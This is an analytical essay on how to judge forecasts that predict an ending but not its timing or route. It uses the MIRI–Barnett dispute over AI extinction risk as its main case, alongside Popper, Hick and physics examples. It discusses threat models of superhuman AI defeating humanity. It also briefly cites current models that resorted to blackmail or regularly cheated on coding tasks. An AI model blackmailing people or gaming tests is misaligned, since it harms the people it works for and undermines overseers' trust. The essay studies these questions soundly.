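# How to judge theories that predict a distant end state but little about the years before it

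## The problem: a confident ending and few predictions before it

An end-state theory predicts how a process will end but leaves largely open when it will end and what will happen on the way. Physics has many. We know that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can trace the path of each molecule. Christian doctrine holds that Christ will return, but according to the Gospels no one knows the day or the hour. Marx expected capitalism to collapse and gave no date. More recently, some AI researchers have come to expect that machines far more capable than people would kill everyone unless their builders first solve problems that nobody has solved yet.

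The prediction about the ice cube deserves near certainty, but people have long argued about the others. Such arguments are usually settled by checking a theory's intermediate predictions, which concern things we can observe before the end state arrives. An end-state theory has few of these, so we need another way to judge how far to trust it.

The most direct dispute about this concerns AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024 (MIRI 2024). It wanted the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, everywhere in the world. It believed nothing less would stop misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended) from destroying humanity. MIRI was glad that others built demonstrations of frightening AI abilities,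 but it would not build them itself, because it thought no demo could really show the abilities that worried it most until it was too late to act.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the pace of AI progress, replied in the comments under MIRI's post. He put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% for this century unless the world pauses AI development. His comment combines several complaints that need different answers. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offer novel predictions about the years before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable, meaning roughly that no observation could contradict it. (A novel prediction is one that a theory's supporters make before the fact and that their rivals do not share.) He also thought that the history of technology justified starting from a low probability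 of extinction. His last complaint was that, as far as he knew, MIRI had in twenty years produced no major prediction that events had confirmed and no important practical insight into AI.

Barnett argued from the general principle that if someone's model of the world is good enough to support sweeping claims with high confidence, it should almost certainly also yield novel predictions about the nearer future. Other people could then use those predictions to check the model.

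Yudkowsky's answer, as Barnett reported it, is that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this "a cop-out" because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason. Forecasters do mostly get worse the further ahead they look, but Barnett's objection allows for exceptions when there is a good reason. Another commenter offered one, pointing out that people can say something sensible about the climate of 2100 while nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

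Barnett returned to the subject eighteen months later, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had published a book-length version of their case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) with his two co-founders at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They asked for a theory with some evidence behind it, while granting that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods produce AI with alien preferences. Such a claim ought to have consequences for the systems that companies are training now. If it has consequences only for future superintelligent systems, the three wrote, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". This is a better demand than the one of 2024. A person can understand one mechanism well without being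 good at forecasting an industry, so it is fairer to ask for a testable consequence of the mechanism than for general skill at prediction.

### What, when and by what route

A forecast can state what will happen, when it will happen, and how it will come about. Being confident about one of these doesn't justify being confident about the others, though people often talk as if it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim the first and disclaim the other two. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's companion website, separates easy calls from hard calls and puts the date among the hard ones. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and wrote in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, though that would have been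 useful. Yudkowsky and Soares add that not knowing the date is no reason to think it is far off, and they suspect that nobody will know it until it is too late for governments to do anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the route in the same way. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, on the same website, that this scenario "isn't a prediction", because even a story whose turns are each plausible becomes very unlikely as a whole after a few of them. If a story has ten turns and each has an 80% chance of going as told, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. The ending can still be likely if most of the other paths also lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do, and that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". So Barnett's version of the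 reply was fair. The argument depends on this claim about the other paths, since ten uncertain turns could equally lead to many different endings.

The book's introduction gives a more everyday example, which Quirk quotes with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. We can confidently predict that someone who buys a lottery ticket won't win, without knowing which numbers they will pick or which will be drawn.

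Forecasts that give a date or a trend but no outcome are just as easy to find. In 2021 the users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later their estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. These estimates cover only when the AI will arrive, so two people could agree on 2033 and disagree about whether anyone would survive its arrival. Similarly, an engineer might extrapolate the falling error rate of language models without predicting what a model with a very low error rate would do.

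Predicting the ending correctly is sometimes easy. In 1903 *The New York Times* sarcastically allowed that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later. The newspaper was right, in a sense, that a flying machine could be built, but a reader who relied on the article would have been badly misled about when. A forecast that something will happen eventually can hardly ever be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline.

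Critics can check a forecast on a particular day if it gives a date, and at each step if it describes the route. If it predicts only the ending, they have to wait for the ending, and if that is human extinction, nobody will be left to check. The forecast in the book's title is also conditional, so it would never be tested if governments did what MIRI asks and nobody built the machines.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

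How much an observation should change someone's mind is a question with a standard mathematical answer, and the rest of the subject leans on it. It needs two quantities. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a theory before counting a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival theory is true. A rival theory here is a competing account that starts from the same facts and predicts a different end. With the prior written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

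new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there are only two theories and someone gives the first a probability of 10%, so its odds are 1 to 9. Now something happens that had a probability of 0.6 under the first theory and 0.3 under the second. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the first theory's probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

If the observation's probability were 0.6 under the second theory as well as the first, the ratio would be 1, the odds would stay at 1 to 9, and the first theory would still have a probability of 10%.

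The difficulty lies in the second case. The first theory made the same prediction in both cases and did equally well, but in the second case its rival made that prediction too. If two theories predict the same things for the next ten years, nothing that happens in those years, however dramatic, can favour either of them.

In the dispute between Barnett and MIRI, the two positions are at least a factor of 16 apart in odds, since a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Four independent observations, each twice as probable on one view as on the other, would be enough to move a person from 20% to 80%. So would 57 independent observations with a ratio of 1.05, but nobody can judge likelihoods that finely for theories stated only in words. Observations that are equally probable on both views would not change the odds, however many there were.

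Some of the argument over present-day AI fits the second case. Chatbots are mostly friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, reply that this is weak evidence about what goes on inside them, because their makers repeatedly trained them to talk that way. On this view, friendly talk is about equally probable whether or not the system's goals are safe, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Both kindness and a plot to poison everyone would explain the cookies, but nobody concludes from this that the poisoning theory is plausible.

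The cookie example is a good one, but it depends on prior knowledge. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they already know a great deal about coworkers and how seldom they murder each other. The dispute is over whether anyone has comparable knowledge about superhuman AI. Barnett and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who predict murder. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the goals that could make an AI act friendly would turn out badly once it pursued them in earnest.

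Barnett and colleagues also reject a likelihood ratio of 1. They wrote that the theory would most naturally predict plots to kill everyone, which users rarely if ever catch, even though millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training. Yudkowsky and Soares cite other observations, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and say these are just what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues find the same behaviour all too human. Each side therefore has a likelihood ratio that favours it, and neither theory is precise enough to show which side's estimate is right.

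A deeper disagreement is about whether observations of today's systems are evidence about the end state. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second. If the divide is sharp, good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Barnett and colleagues instead see a long continuum, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to shut off but can't conquer the world. If AI passes through many such stages, people can observe each one and have a chance to correct the problems they find, and the two theories should make different predictions well before the end.

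A December 2025 review in Lawfare remarked that Yudkowsky's pessimism had remained stable since 2022, while much had changed in AI. A likelihood ratio near 1 would explain this stability, which critics find suspicious. If a person's theory and its rivals both allowed for those changes, the person should remain as pessimistic as before. Someone ignoring the evidence would do the same, so stability alone doesn't show whether a person has considered the evidence.

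### What has to be settled

If observations have moved neither side much, the 80% and the 20% must come mostly from priors. MIRI's figure comes from an argument about what very capable machines would do. Barnett's comes in good part from the record of earlier technologies, and so depends on AI being the same sort of thing as cars and electricity. The two sides can't simply wait and see, because MIRI expects the decisive observation to arrive too late for anyone to use, and Barnett, who thinks AI will most likely be very good for people now alive, counts a shutdown as a heavy loss.

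The first question is whether anyone can know an ending without knowing the route. People can with ice cubes, so we need to ask what makes that possible and whether the same is true of AI. The second is whether being unfalsifiable in the near term should count against a theory. By the arithmetic above, a theory that agrees with its rival about the next ten years loses no support to it as those years pass. Yet Barnett treats the lack of novel predictions as a reason for doubt, and he may be right for reasons the arithmetic leaves out. The third is how someone should choose between two such theories now, when observation can't decide, and whether the theories disagree on some nearer question after all. The fourth is how much weight to give a forecaster's record. Barnett counts twenty years without a confirmed major prediction against MIRI, but it is not obvious how much we can learn from a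 record on nearer questions about an ending nobody has yet observed.

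## When an ending is easier to predict than the route

It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) uses this example to show that predictability need not decline with distance in time. The later prediction is easier because the traveller is heading for a particular place and will make up for wrong turns and missed trains. If she were wandering without a plan, her location would be harder to predict after five hours than after one. So anyone who claims that an ending is easier to predict than the route needs a reason specific to the process in question, and several quite different reasons can support such a claim.

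### What makes an ending predictable

If 20 grams of ice at 0°C are put into 200 grams of water at 80°C, in a flask that lets no heat out, the ice will melt and the flask will settle at about 65°C. We can work this out without tracking the molecules, because the final temperature depends only on the total energy and the starting amounts of ice and water, neither of which depends on how the molecules move. Stirring would make the flask settle sooner, but at the same temperature. With 200 grams of ice and 50 grams of water at the same starting temperatures, only about a quarter of the ice would melt, and the flask would stay at 0°C.

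By the same arithmetic, the water around the 20-gram cube should be at about 72°C when half of the cube has melted. Someone who doesn't know how long the melting will take can still make this prediction and use a thermometer to check whether it is wrong.

Chemical reactions also tend towards equilibrium, and chemists can often predict the stable products more easily than the short-lived compounds that form on the way, some of which they can hardly observe. But a reaction can be too slow to reach its stable state in practice. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, diamond is less stable than graphite but turns into it too slowly for anyone to notice. Anyone arguing from equilibrium therefore has to show both that a particular state is the stable one and that the process will reach it soon enough to matter.

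Radioactive decay is predictable for another reason. An atom with a half-life of one minute has a constant hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If that probability is h, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − h)^n. For this atom h is 50% a minute, so it has a 50% chance of surviving one minute, about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten, and about a 9 in 10^19 chance of surviving an hour. Nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed by the end of the hour.

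This works only if a decayed atom stays decayed and the hazard doesn't fade. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this year, and that chance halves every year. Then the chance that it never happens is about 81%, even though the hazard never reaches zero. With a steady 10% a year, the chance of avoiding it for fifty years is about half of one percent. Bostrom makes the same point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover: if each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern for good, the pattern will end with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. He also thinks the yearly risk of human extinction might fall a lot once people lived on several planets, so extinction need not be certain on any timescale that matters to us.

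Nothing about a single radioactive atom shows that it is about to decay, since an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. Physicists trust the half-life because they can watch large numbers of atoms. If the half-life is one minute, about 500,000 of a million atoms will be left after a minute, and the count will rarely be off by more than 1,500. We can't check predictions of human extinction this way because there is only one humanity. Estimating a hazard from years in which nothing happened is a separate calculation.

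The usual example in arguments about AI is the climate, which is predictable because averaging removes noise. Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but the average of a thousand throws will almost certainly lie between 3.3 and 3.7. This kind of prediction requires the throws to be independent, or nearly so, and the die to be fair or loaded in a known way. When a commenter brought up the climate of 2100, Barnett replied that comparing it with the weather means comparing an average with a single point. He said the right comparison was with the climate of 2040, which he did not think was harder to predict than that of 2100.

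I think this reply is correct about averages.

An average is easier to predict than a single value at any date, but predicting it still requires knowing what drives it. The 2007 projections for 2100 that Bostrom cites ranged from 1.8°C of warming in the lowest scenario to 4.0°C in the highest, largely because nobody knew how much greenhouse gas people would emit. Each scenario also implies how warm 2040 and 2070 should be.

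Another commenter did find a climate forecast that gets easier with time. The commenter roughly estimated a 60% chance that the Gulf Stream will still be flowing in 2040 and a less than 5% chance that it will be in 2100. But this example assumes that the current will not restart once it has collapsed, so it works like the decaying atom and has little to do with averages.

People who expect AI to defeat humanity often compare it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, but a person who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Under the Elo system, which predicts results from players' ratings, a win is worth one point and a draw half. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, or 0.99 for an 800-point lead.

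The prediction that Stockfish will win is so safe because the rules are fixed, the players have opposite goals and start with equal forces, and people have watched such programs play many games. The equal start matters, because a grandmaster who began a queen ahead would usually beat Stockfish in a slow game. Someone who can't name the program's next move can still predict that a good judge would probably prefer its position after thirty moves.

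The weakest of these reasons is a proof that something is possible. Birds fly, so no law of nature stops heavy objects from flying, and Leonardo da Vinci could see this four centuries before the Wright brothers. His machines had flapping wings, unlike the aeroplanes that eventually flew. He could infer almost nothing from birds about what engineers would build first or when, and strictly speaking he couldn't conclude that anyone would ever succeed.

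An argument that something will happen because it is possible needs a further claim, such as Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom points out that this could be false, because a technology might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop however long people tried. The conjecture also covers only what people will be able to do, which they may never do. Several countries, for example, have been able to fight a large nuclear war for decades and have not fought one.

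### When error grows with distance

Most forecasts have none of these supports. If someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin and steps one metre right for heads or left for tails, their typical distance from the start after n steps is the square root of n metres, which is 2 metres after 4 steps, 10 after 100 and 20 after 400. The best guess of their position is always the starting point, but that guess becomes less accurate as the number of steps grows. Forecasts about societies are harder still because the odds themselves may change. Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, argues that it is most defensible to project a stable trend into the near future, and that longer projections are less certain because structures and behaviour are likely to change in the meantime.

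If the walker's coin instead comes up heads 55% of the time, the chance of being to the right of the start is 55% after one step, about 82% after 100 steps and more than 99.9% after 1,000. But the walker's exact position becomes harder to predict, with a typical error of about 10 metres after 100 steps and more than 30 after 1,000. So Barnett's rule that forecasts get worse further into the future and Yudkowsky's claim that endpoints are easier to predict can both be true of the same walk, if the rule is about the walker's exact position and the claim is about which side of the start the walker ends up on.

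The prediction then depends on knowing that the coin is biased and will stay biased. Someone who mistook a lucky run for a bias would become more confident the further ahead they looked, without justification.

### Popper's condition

The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed a general test in his 1948 address "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Science mostly supplies conditional predictions. Astronomers can still prophesy an eclipse because they know the laws of motion and know that the conditions those laws require will continue to hold. Popper argued that such long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", meaning that outside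 events don't interfere with them, their conditions stay the same, and they repeat themselves. The solar system comes close to this, with its regular orbits and the empty space around it, but he thought that modern society obviously did not.

The Sun's future is a good test of the condition. In about five billion years the Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core, swell into a red giant and finally shrink to a white dwarf. It is well isolated, but it isn't stationary, and it will go through all this only once. Astronomers are confident anyway, because they can see many other stars at every stage of the same process, and the physics involved isn't changing. They also predict that in the meantime the Sun should brighten by roughly 10% every billion years.

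Taken literally, Popper's condition is too strict, because it would also rule out predictions about the ice cube, which melts only once. A looser version seems right, in which either the system or others enough like it must have gone through the process before, so that people have been able to check the laws they are relying on.

Marx's prediction fails even the looser version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises Popper's reading of Marx, in which capitalism was the second-to-last stage of history, and its inefficiency, instability and injustice would inevitably lead to revolution and then to communism. No capitalist economy had gone through that process, so nobody could have checked the supposed law on earlier cases. The system was also not isolated from the prediction. In the 1880s Bismarck brought in social insurance for German workers, partly to draw them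 away from the socialists.

Marx did make intermediate predictions, such as that economic crises would keep getting more severe. But Popper would have objected to treating such a tendency as a law. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, so it has to be explained before anyone can base a prophecy on it. Scholars dispute whether Popper was fair to Marx. Understanding Society's *Revisiting Popper* (2009) leaves that question open but accepts his general point that sociology and economics can't provide theories that predict large historical changes.

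Another of Popper's arguments applies more directly to AI. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. This goes too far, because some predictions hold whatever anyone discovers. For example, no future discovery will make a perpetual-motion machine work. But the argument does count against forecasts that depend on whether people will solve a particular problem, such as how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend. Neither pessimists nor optimists can know whether anyone will solve that problem in time.

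Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence, because their thesis is conditional. As Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, it concerns what follows if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Building one with a sufficiently different technique would not test the thesis. Popper approved of conditional predictions, but people trust those about eclipses or ice because they have tested the laws behind them. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so support for the thesis has to come from something other than such tests.

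### Easy calls and attractors

In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", Yudkowsky and Soares describe successful forecasting as a search for the aspects of the future that are easy to call. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Some concern ordinary life, such as that your lottery ticket will lose and that Stockfish will beat you at chess. Others are calls people could have made in the past, such as predicting in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, or in 2006 that a superintelligence would be able to predict how some carefully chosen proteins fold. The rest are about the end state: artificial minds will exceed human ones, a superintelligence could defeat humanity, it will not dutifully serve the people who made it, and it will use the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors.

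Predictions of an ending can have very different kinds of support. We know the odds of a lottery because somebody designed it. We know about Stockfish from its games, and about protein folding from the fact that proteins fold. The claim that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity is about ability, while the claim that it *will* leave no survivors is also about what it would want. Quirk accepts the claim about ability but is less persuaded by the claims about what the AI would do, and objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her airliner broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death.

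Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 1999, when he was about twenty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of his forecasts, quotes the passage. He wrote that civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out. He saw these as the two stable states, or "attractors", so civilisation would end up in one of them even if it took a billion years and many wars and recoveries. He also guessed that this would happen soon, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

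The random walk shows what such an argument can establish. Suppose the walker with the fair coin starts in a corridor ten metres long with a trapdoor at each end, three metres from the left one. The walker is certain to fall through a trapdoor eventually, after 21 steps on average, and the chance that it will be the left one is 70%. We get the certainty from the trapdoors alone, but to work out the 70% we need to know where the walker started and that the coin is fair.

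In 1999 Yudkowsky thought of superintelligence as the good ending. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he named nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted to build an AI before nanotechnology arrived. He now expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it by present methods. The attractor argument is compatible with both views, so it can't be a reason to prefer the later one.

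The argument also assumes that the system keeps changing. Bostrom describes a possible third ending in which a very stable political system, with far greater powers of surveillance, chooses to keep things as they are. He thinks this would be difficult, because a decision to give up some line of technology would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. By that standard, the worldwide halt that MIRI wants would be a delay unless it were permanent or people used the time to find a safe method.

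### The argument about AI, premise by premise

The argument of the book needs roughly the following premises:

1. If AI research continues, someone will build an AI far more capable than people.
2. If its builders use methods like today's, it will have goals that they did not intend.
3. It will be able to defeat humanity.
4. In pursuing its goals, it will leave no human survivors.
5. Its builders will get no second try, because they can't correct an AI that has become so powerful.

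If everyone's death depended on all five, each would need a probability of about 96%, given the ones before it, for the conclusion to reach 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that these are easy to predict, unlike the events of a story, because each can come true in many different ways.

Barnett mostly grants the first premise. He agrees that superintelligence is possible, that people will develop it one day and that they should be careful when they do. The example of birds and flight fits this premise well, because human brains show that intelligence is physically possible and there is no obvious reason they should be the limit.

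The second premise resembles the lottery ticket example. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which goals an AI will end up with. They argue that nobody could have predicted, by watching human ancestors evolve, that their descendants would love ice cream, and that an AI's tastes will be just as hard to foresee. They conclude that its goals are very unlikely to be good for us. This reasoning is sound if good goals are rare and an AI's goals are picked more or less at random. But training is an attempt to make good goals more likely, and the disagreement is over how well it works.

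Barnett and colleagues think training shapes an AI's values rather well. Evolution could shape human desires only through the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's AI, directly adjusts all of a network's internal numbers. They think this is closer to the way a brain learns, and give the example of a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. We can predict quite reliably that the child will come to think so too. The example shows that training can produce a predictable value, but not that the value will survive once the learner has far more power and many more options, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

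The corresponding step in physics is much better supported. Almost all arrangements of the molecules lead to melted ice, and physicists have a well-tested rule for how probable each arrangement is. Nobody has such a rule for the goals of an AI. To get from "most possible goals would be bad for us" to "the AI's goals will probably be bad for us", we need a further assumption about which goals training tends to produce.

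The comparison with Stockfish applies to the third and fourth premises. Barnett asked why building an AI should mean playing a zero-sum game against it, and why there would be two players, with all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, or want anything at all, and what winning would mean. An AI might end up with more resources than people have, or it might kill everyone, and these are very different outcomes for people.

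The book has a partial answer. As Barnett and colleagues describe its account, the AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, so they wouldn't need to want to beat us. That answers the question about motive, but it also makes chess a poorer comparison, since Stockfish only tries to win. We could then use chess only to predict what would happen if people tried to stop a much more capable AI, not whether the AI's projects would require the whole Earth.

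The question about the number of players is harder to answer. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to enslaved dragons who, once fully grown, look at each other, nod, and roast their owners. The parable was a reply to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly, but it assumes that the dragons would side with one another. Their comparison with the Aztecs facing guns has a similar problem. The Spanish fought alongside many local allies, and although the conquest was a catastrophe for the Aztecs, well over a million people still speak their language. History supports the prediction that the side with much better technology tends to win, but it is a poorer guide to whether anyone on the other side survives.

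Barnett also asked which equilibrium was meant. Chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to settle into a particular state. He had seen no comparable argument that the world would settle into a predictable state after superhuman AI arrived, regardless of how people had developed it. Even with such an argument, one would need further evidence that everybody would be dead in that state.

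If the fifth premise is true, a single failure is enough to make the ending final, as with the atom. If engineers can correct AIs that are powerful but not yet all-powerful, as Barnett and colleagues expect, then they learn from each failure, and the hazard may fall quickly enough that the worst never happens.

### Whether knowledge of an ending shows up earlier

Another participant in the same discussion stated Barnett's demand for earlier predictions more carefully. A theory about a later time usually makes some predictions of its own about the time before it, though it can't predict everything about that time. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it beforehand, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month, even if they couldn't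 say how hard it would be to make a vaccine. A theory that predicts the climate of 2100 usually predicts something about the climate of earlier decades too.

This demand is fair, and most of the predictable endings above would meet it. One reply was that flight would not, since people who inferred from birds that humans could fly were right without having a theory of the steps in between. Barnett answered that saying superintelligence is possible or dangerous is very different from saying that doom is more than 80% likely this century without a pause. His answer seems right, because the inference from birds supports only the more modest kind of claim.

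A second reply was that a correct theory might make useless intermediate predictions, because the signs might appear too late to act on, or everybody might expect them anyway. The commenter who made this point predicted that a fairly safe AI, able to do many office jobs, would probably come before any deadly one, but doubted that being right about this would persuade anybody. It shouldn't, because people who expect no catastrophe predict the same thing, so the likelihood ratio favors neither view.

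Yudkowsky has at times said he thought it most likely that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly fell over dead. This prediction conflicts with the view that AI will first speed up growth enormously. But as long as growth stays ordinary, observations of it won't distinguish his prediction from the view that nothing terrible will happen.

A single radioactive atom is the best counterexample to the demand for early predictions. It shows no sign that it will decay, yet we can be nearly certain it will because we have observed other atoms like it. Similar cases, where they exist, can therefore give us confidence in a theory that predicts nothing unusual before the end state. For superhuman AI, the obvious similar cases are today's AI systems, and one commenter suggested that the whole dispute depends on whether observations of them apply to later systems.

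Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behaviour in current AIs carries over poorly to more powerful ones, yet they cite bad behaviour in current AIs as evidence for their theory. These positions can be consistent. A bridge that sags under a bicycle will not carry a lorry, but one that holds the bicycle might not carry a lorry either. Still, if sagging would have made us less confident in the bridge, seeing it hold should make us at least a little more confident.

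## What "unfalsifiable" means and whether it counts against a theory

People usually call a theory unfalsifiable as a criticism, but they may mean any of four things, only one of which is damning in itself.

In the strictest sense, a theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could contradict it. One example is the forecast that tomorrow will be either wet or dry. It can't be wrong because it excludes nothing, and nobody learns anything from it for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is falsifiable, because they would plainly be wrong if a company built a superintelligence with today's methods and people were still thriving a century later.

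Sometimes people who call a theory unfalsifiable only mean that nobody can test it yet. String theory, a proposed fundamental theory of particle physics, differs from established theories only at extremely high energies. The philosopher John Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, points out that physicists may never be able to run the experiments. But it is easy to give up on testing a theory too soon. Someone who had spent their whole life in a bunker might see no way to test Newton's claim that all objects attract each other, since nothing around them seems drawn to anything else. Yet in 1798 Henry Cavendish used a rod hung from a wire to measure the pull of heavy lead balls on smaller ones, an experiment that would also work in a bunker.

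A test may also be possible only when it is too late to use the result. In *Theology and Verification* (1960), the philosopher of religion John Hick imagined a geologist who predicts that ice will cover the Earth in 15 million years. If humanity died out before the ice came, Hick thought we could call the prediction verified or not, but for his own purposes he required somebody to be there to verify it. By that standard, nobody could ever verify a prediction that AI will kill everyone, though people could refute it by surviving.

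Finally, a theory may make the same predictions as its rival for as long as anyone can watch. Observations during that time then favour neither theory, as the arithmetic of likelihood ratios showed.

Barnett complained that MIRI had little to say about the years before the catastrophe. So he must have meant that the decisive test of its theory comes too late, or that until then we can't distinguish the theory from milder ones, rather than that no possible observation would contradict it.

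### "Some day" and "never"

Karl Popper made falsifiability famous with *Logik der Forschung*, published in 1935. David Hume had argued that we can't justify conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones without arguing in a circle. Popper accepted this and, as Norton explains, proposed that science should do without such conclusions. Instead, a scientist makes a bold conjecture and tests a prediction derived from it. If the prediction fails, the scientist moves on to a new conjecture. If it succeeds, the conjecture has survived a test but, on Popper's view, is no more probable than before. A theory that could not fail a test had no place in this process, so Popper did not count it as science, though he did not conclude that it was false.

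One observation can refute a general claim, but no number of observations can prove it. The reverse holds for claims that something exists. Norton gives the example that all electrons have the same value of a quantum property called spin. A single electron with a different spin would refute this, but nobody could refute the claim that such an electron exists somewhere, because nobody can check them all. So by Popper's criterion, a claim can be scientific while its denial is not. The logician Carl Hempel raised this kind of objection against Popper.

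A forecast without a deadline works in the same way, with days in place of electrons.

| Claim | Can we verify it by waiting? | Can we refute it by waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen some day | Yes, if it happens | No |
| It will never happen | No | Yes, if it happens |
| It will happen before 2100 | Yes, if it happens in time | Yes, when 2100 arrives |

If only falsifiable claims deserved belief, we would always have to believe that something will never happen rather than that it will happen some day, because no amount of waiting can refute the second claim. For example, we would have to believe that the Sun will never run out of hydrogen.

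Hick illustrated the asymmetry with the claim that the decimals of π contain three sevens in a row. He thought nobody had found such a run. Somebody might find one later, but calculating more digits could never show that there wasn't one. In fact, a run of four sevens begins at the 1,589th decimal place, and a computer had calculated π that far in 1949. His reasoning still holds for longer runs.

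The forecast that Barnett attributed to people at MIRI has a deadline, the end of this century. If the world never pauses AI development and people are still alive in 2101, the likelihood ratio will be more than 4 in Barnett's favour, because he gave that outcome a probability of more than 80% and they gave it less than 20%. The forecast is therefore testable, but the result would come too late for anyone deciding now whether to pause.

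### Hick's two travellers

Hick was answering philosophers such as Antony Flew, who had asked what conceivable state of affairs would be incompatible with God's existence. If believers could name none, it was unclear whether they were asserting anything.

In Hick's parable, two men travel along a road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere, but it is the only road, so both must take it. They meet the same pleasant stretches and the same dangers. The believer takes the pleasant parts as encouragement and the hardships as lessons in endurance prepared by the city's king, while his companion puts both down to luck. They don't expect different things around the next corner. But when they turn the last one, it will be clear that one of them has been right all along. Hick concluded that the two men disagree about a fact, although nothing before the last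 corner could settle it.

Hick meant this only as a claim about meaning. He wrote that believers can't use the experience they expect at the end as evidence for God now. He also accepted that the test could confirm survival after death but never refute it, because if death is the end, nobody will be around to discover it. Survival alone wouldn't verify Christianity either, since an atheist might wake up after death and regard it as a surprising natural fact. Hick thought that two experiences together would remove all reasonable doubt: the fulfilment of God's purpose for one's life, and communion with God as Christ had revealed him. He noted that Christian teaching sets no date for the fulfilment, so nobody can ever show that it won't come.

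In *Eschatological Verification* (1963), the philosopher Kai Nielsen replied that Hick had assumed what he was trying to explain. People can recognise an experience as the fulfilment of God's purpose only if they already understand what it would mean for God to have one. Hick had compared believers to a child who has only a vague idea of being grown up but will recognise it when it happens. Nielsen objected that children see adults every day, while nobody is acquainted with God's purpose in that way. Indirect evidence doesn't avoid the problem, since a father can infer from the laughter downstairs that his children are playing only because he knows what it would be like to see them play.

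Another critic argued in 1976 that Hick's own assumptions make the existence of the Christian God falsifiable in principle as well as verifiable. Hick later changed his account, and Mackie's *Concerning ‘Eschatological Verification Reconsidered’* (1987) examined the changes after twenty-five years of debate.

Nielsen questions whether we understand the description of the Celestial City. That is a serious objection to Hick's theology, but it doesn't affect the logic of the parable. We understand what it would mean for every human being to be dead, so a prediction of extinction is a real claim about the world even if nothing that happens before then can test it.

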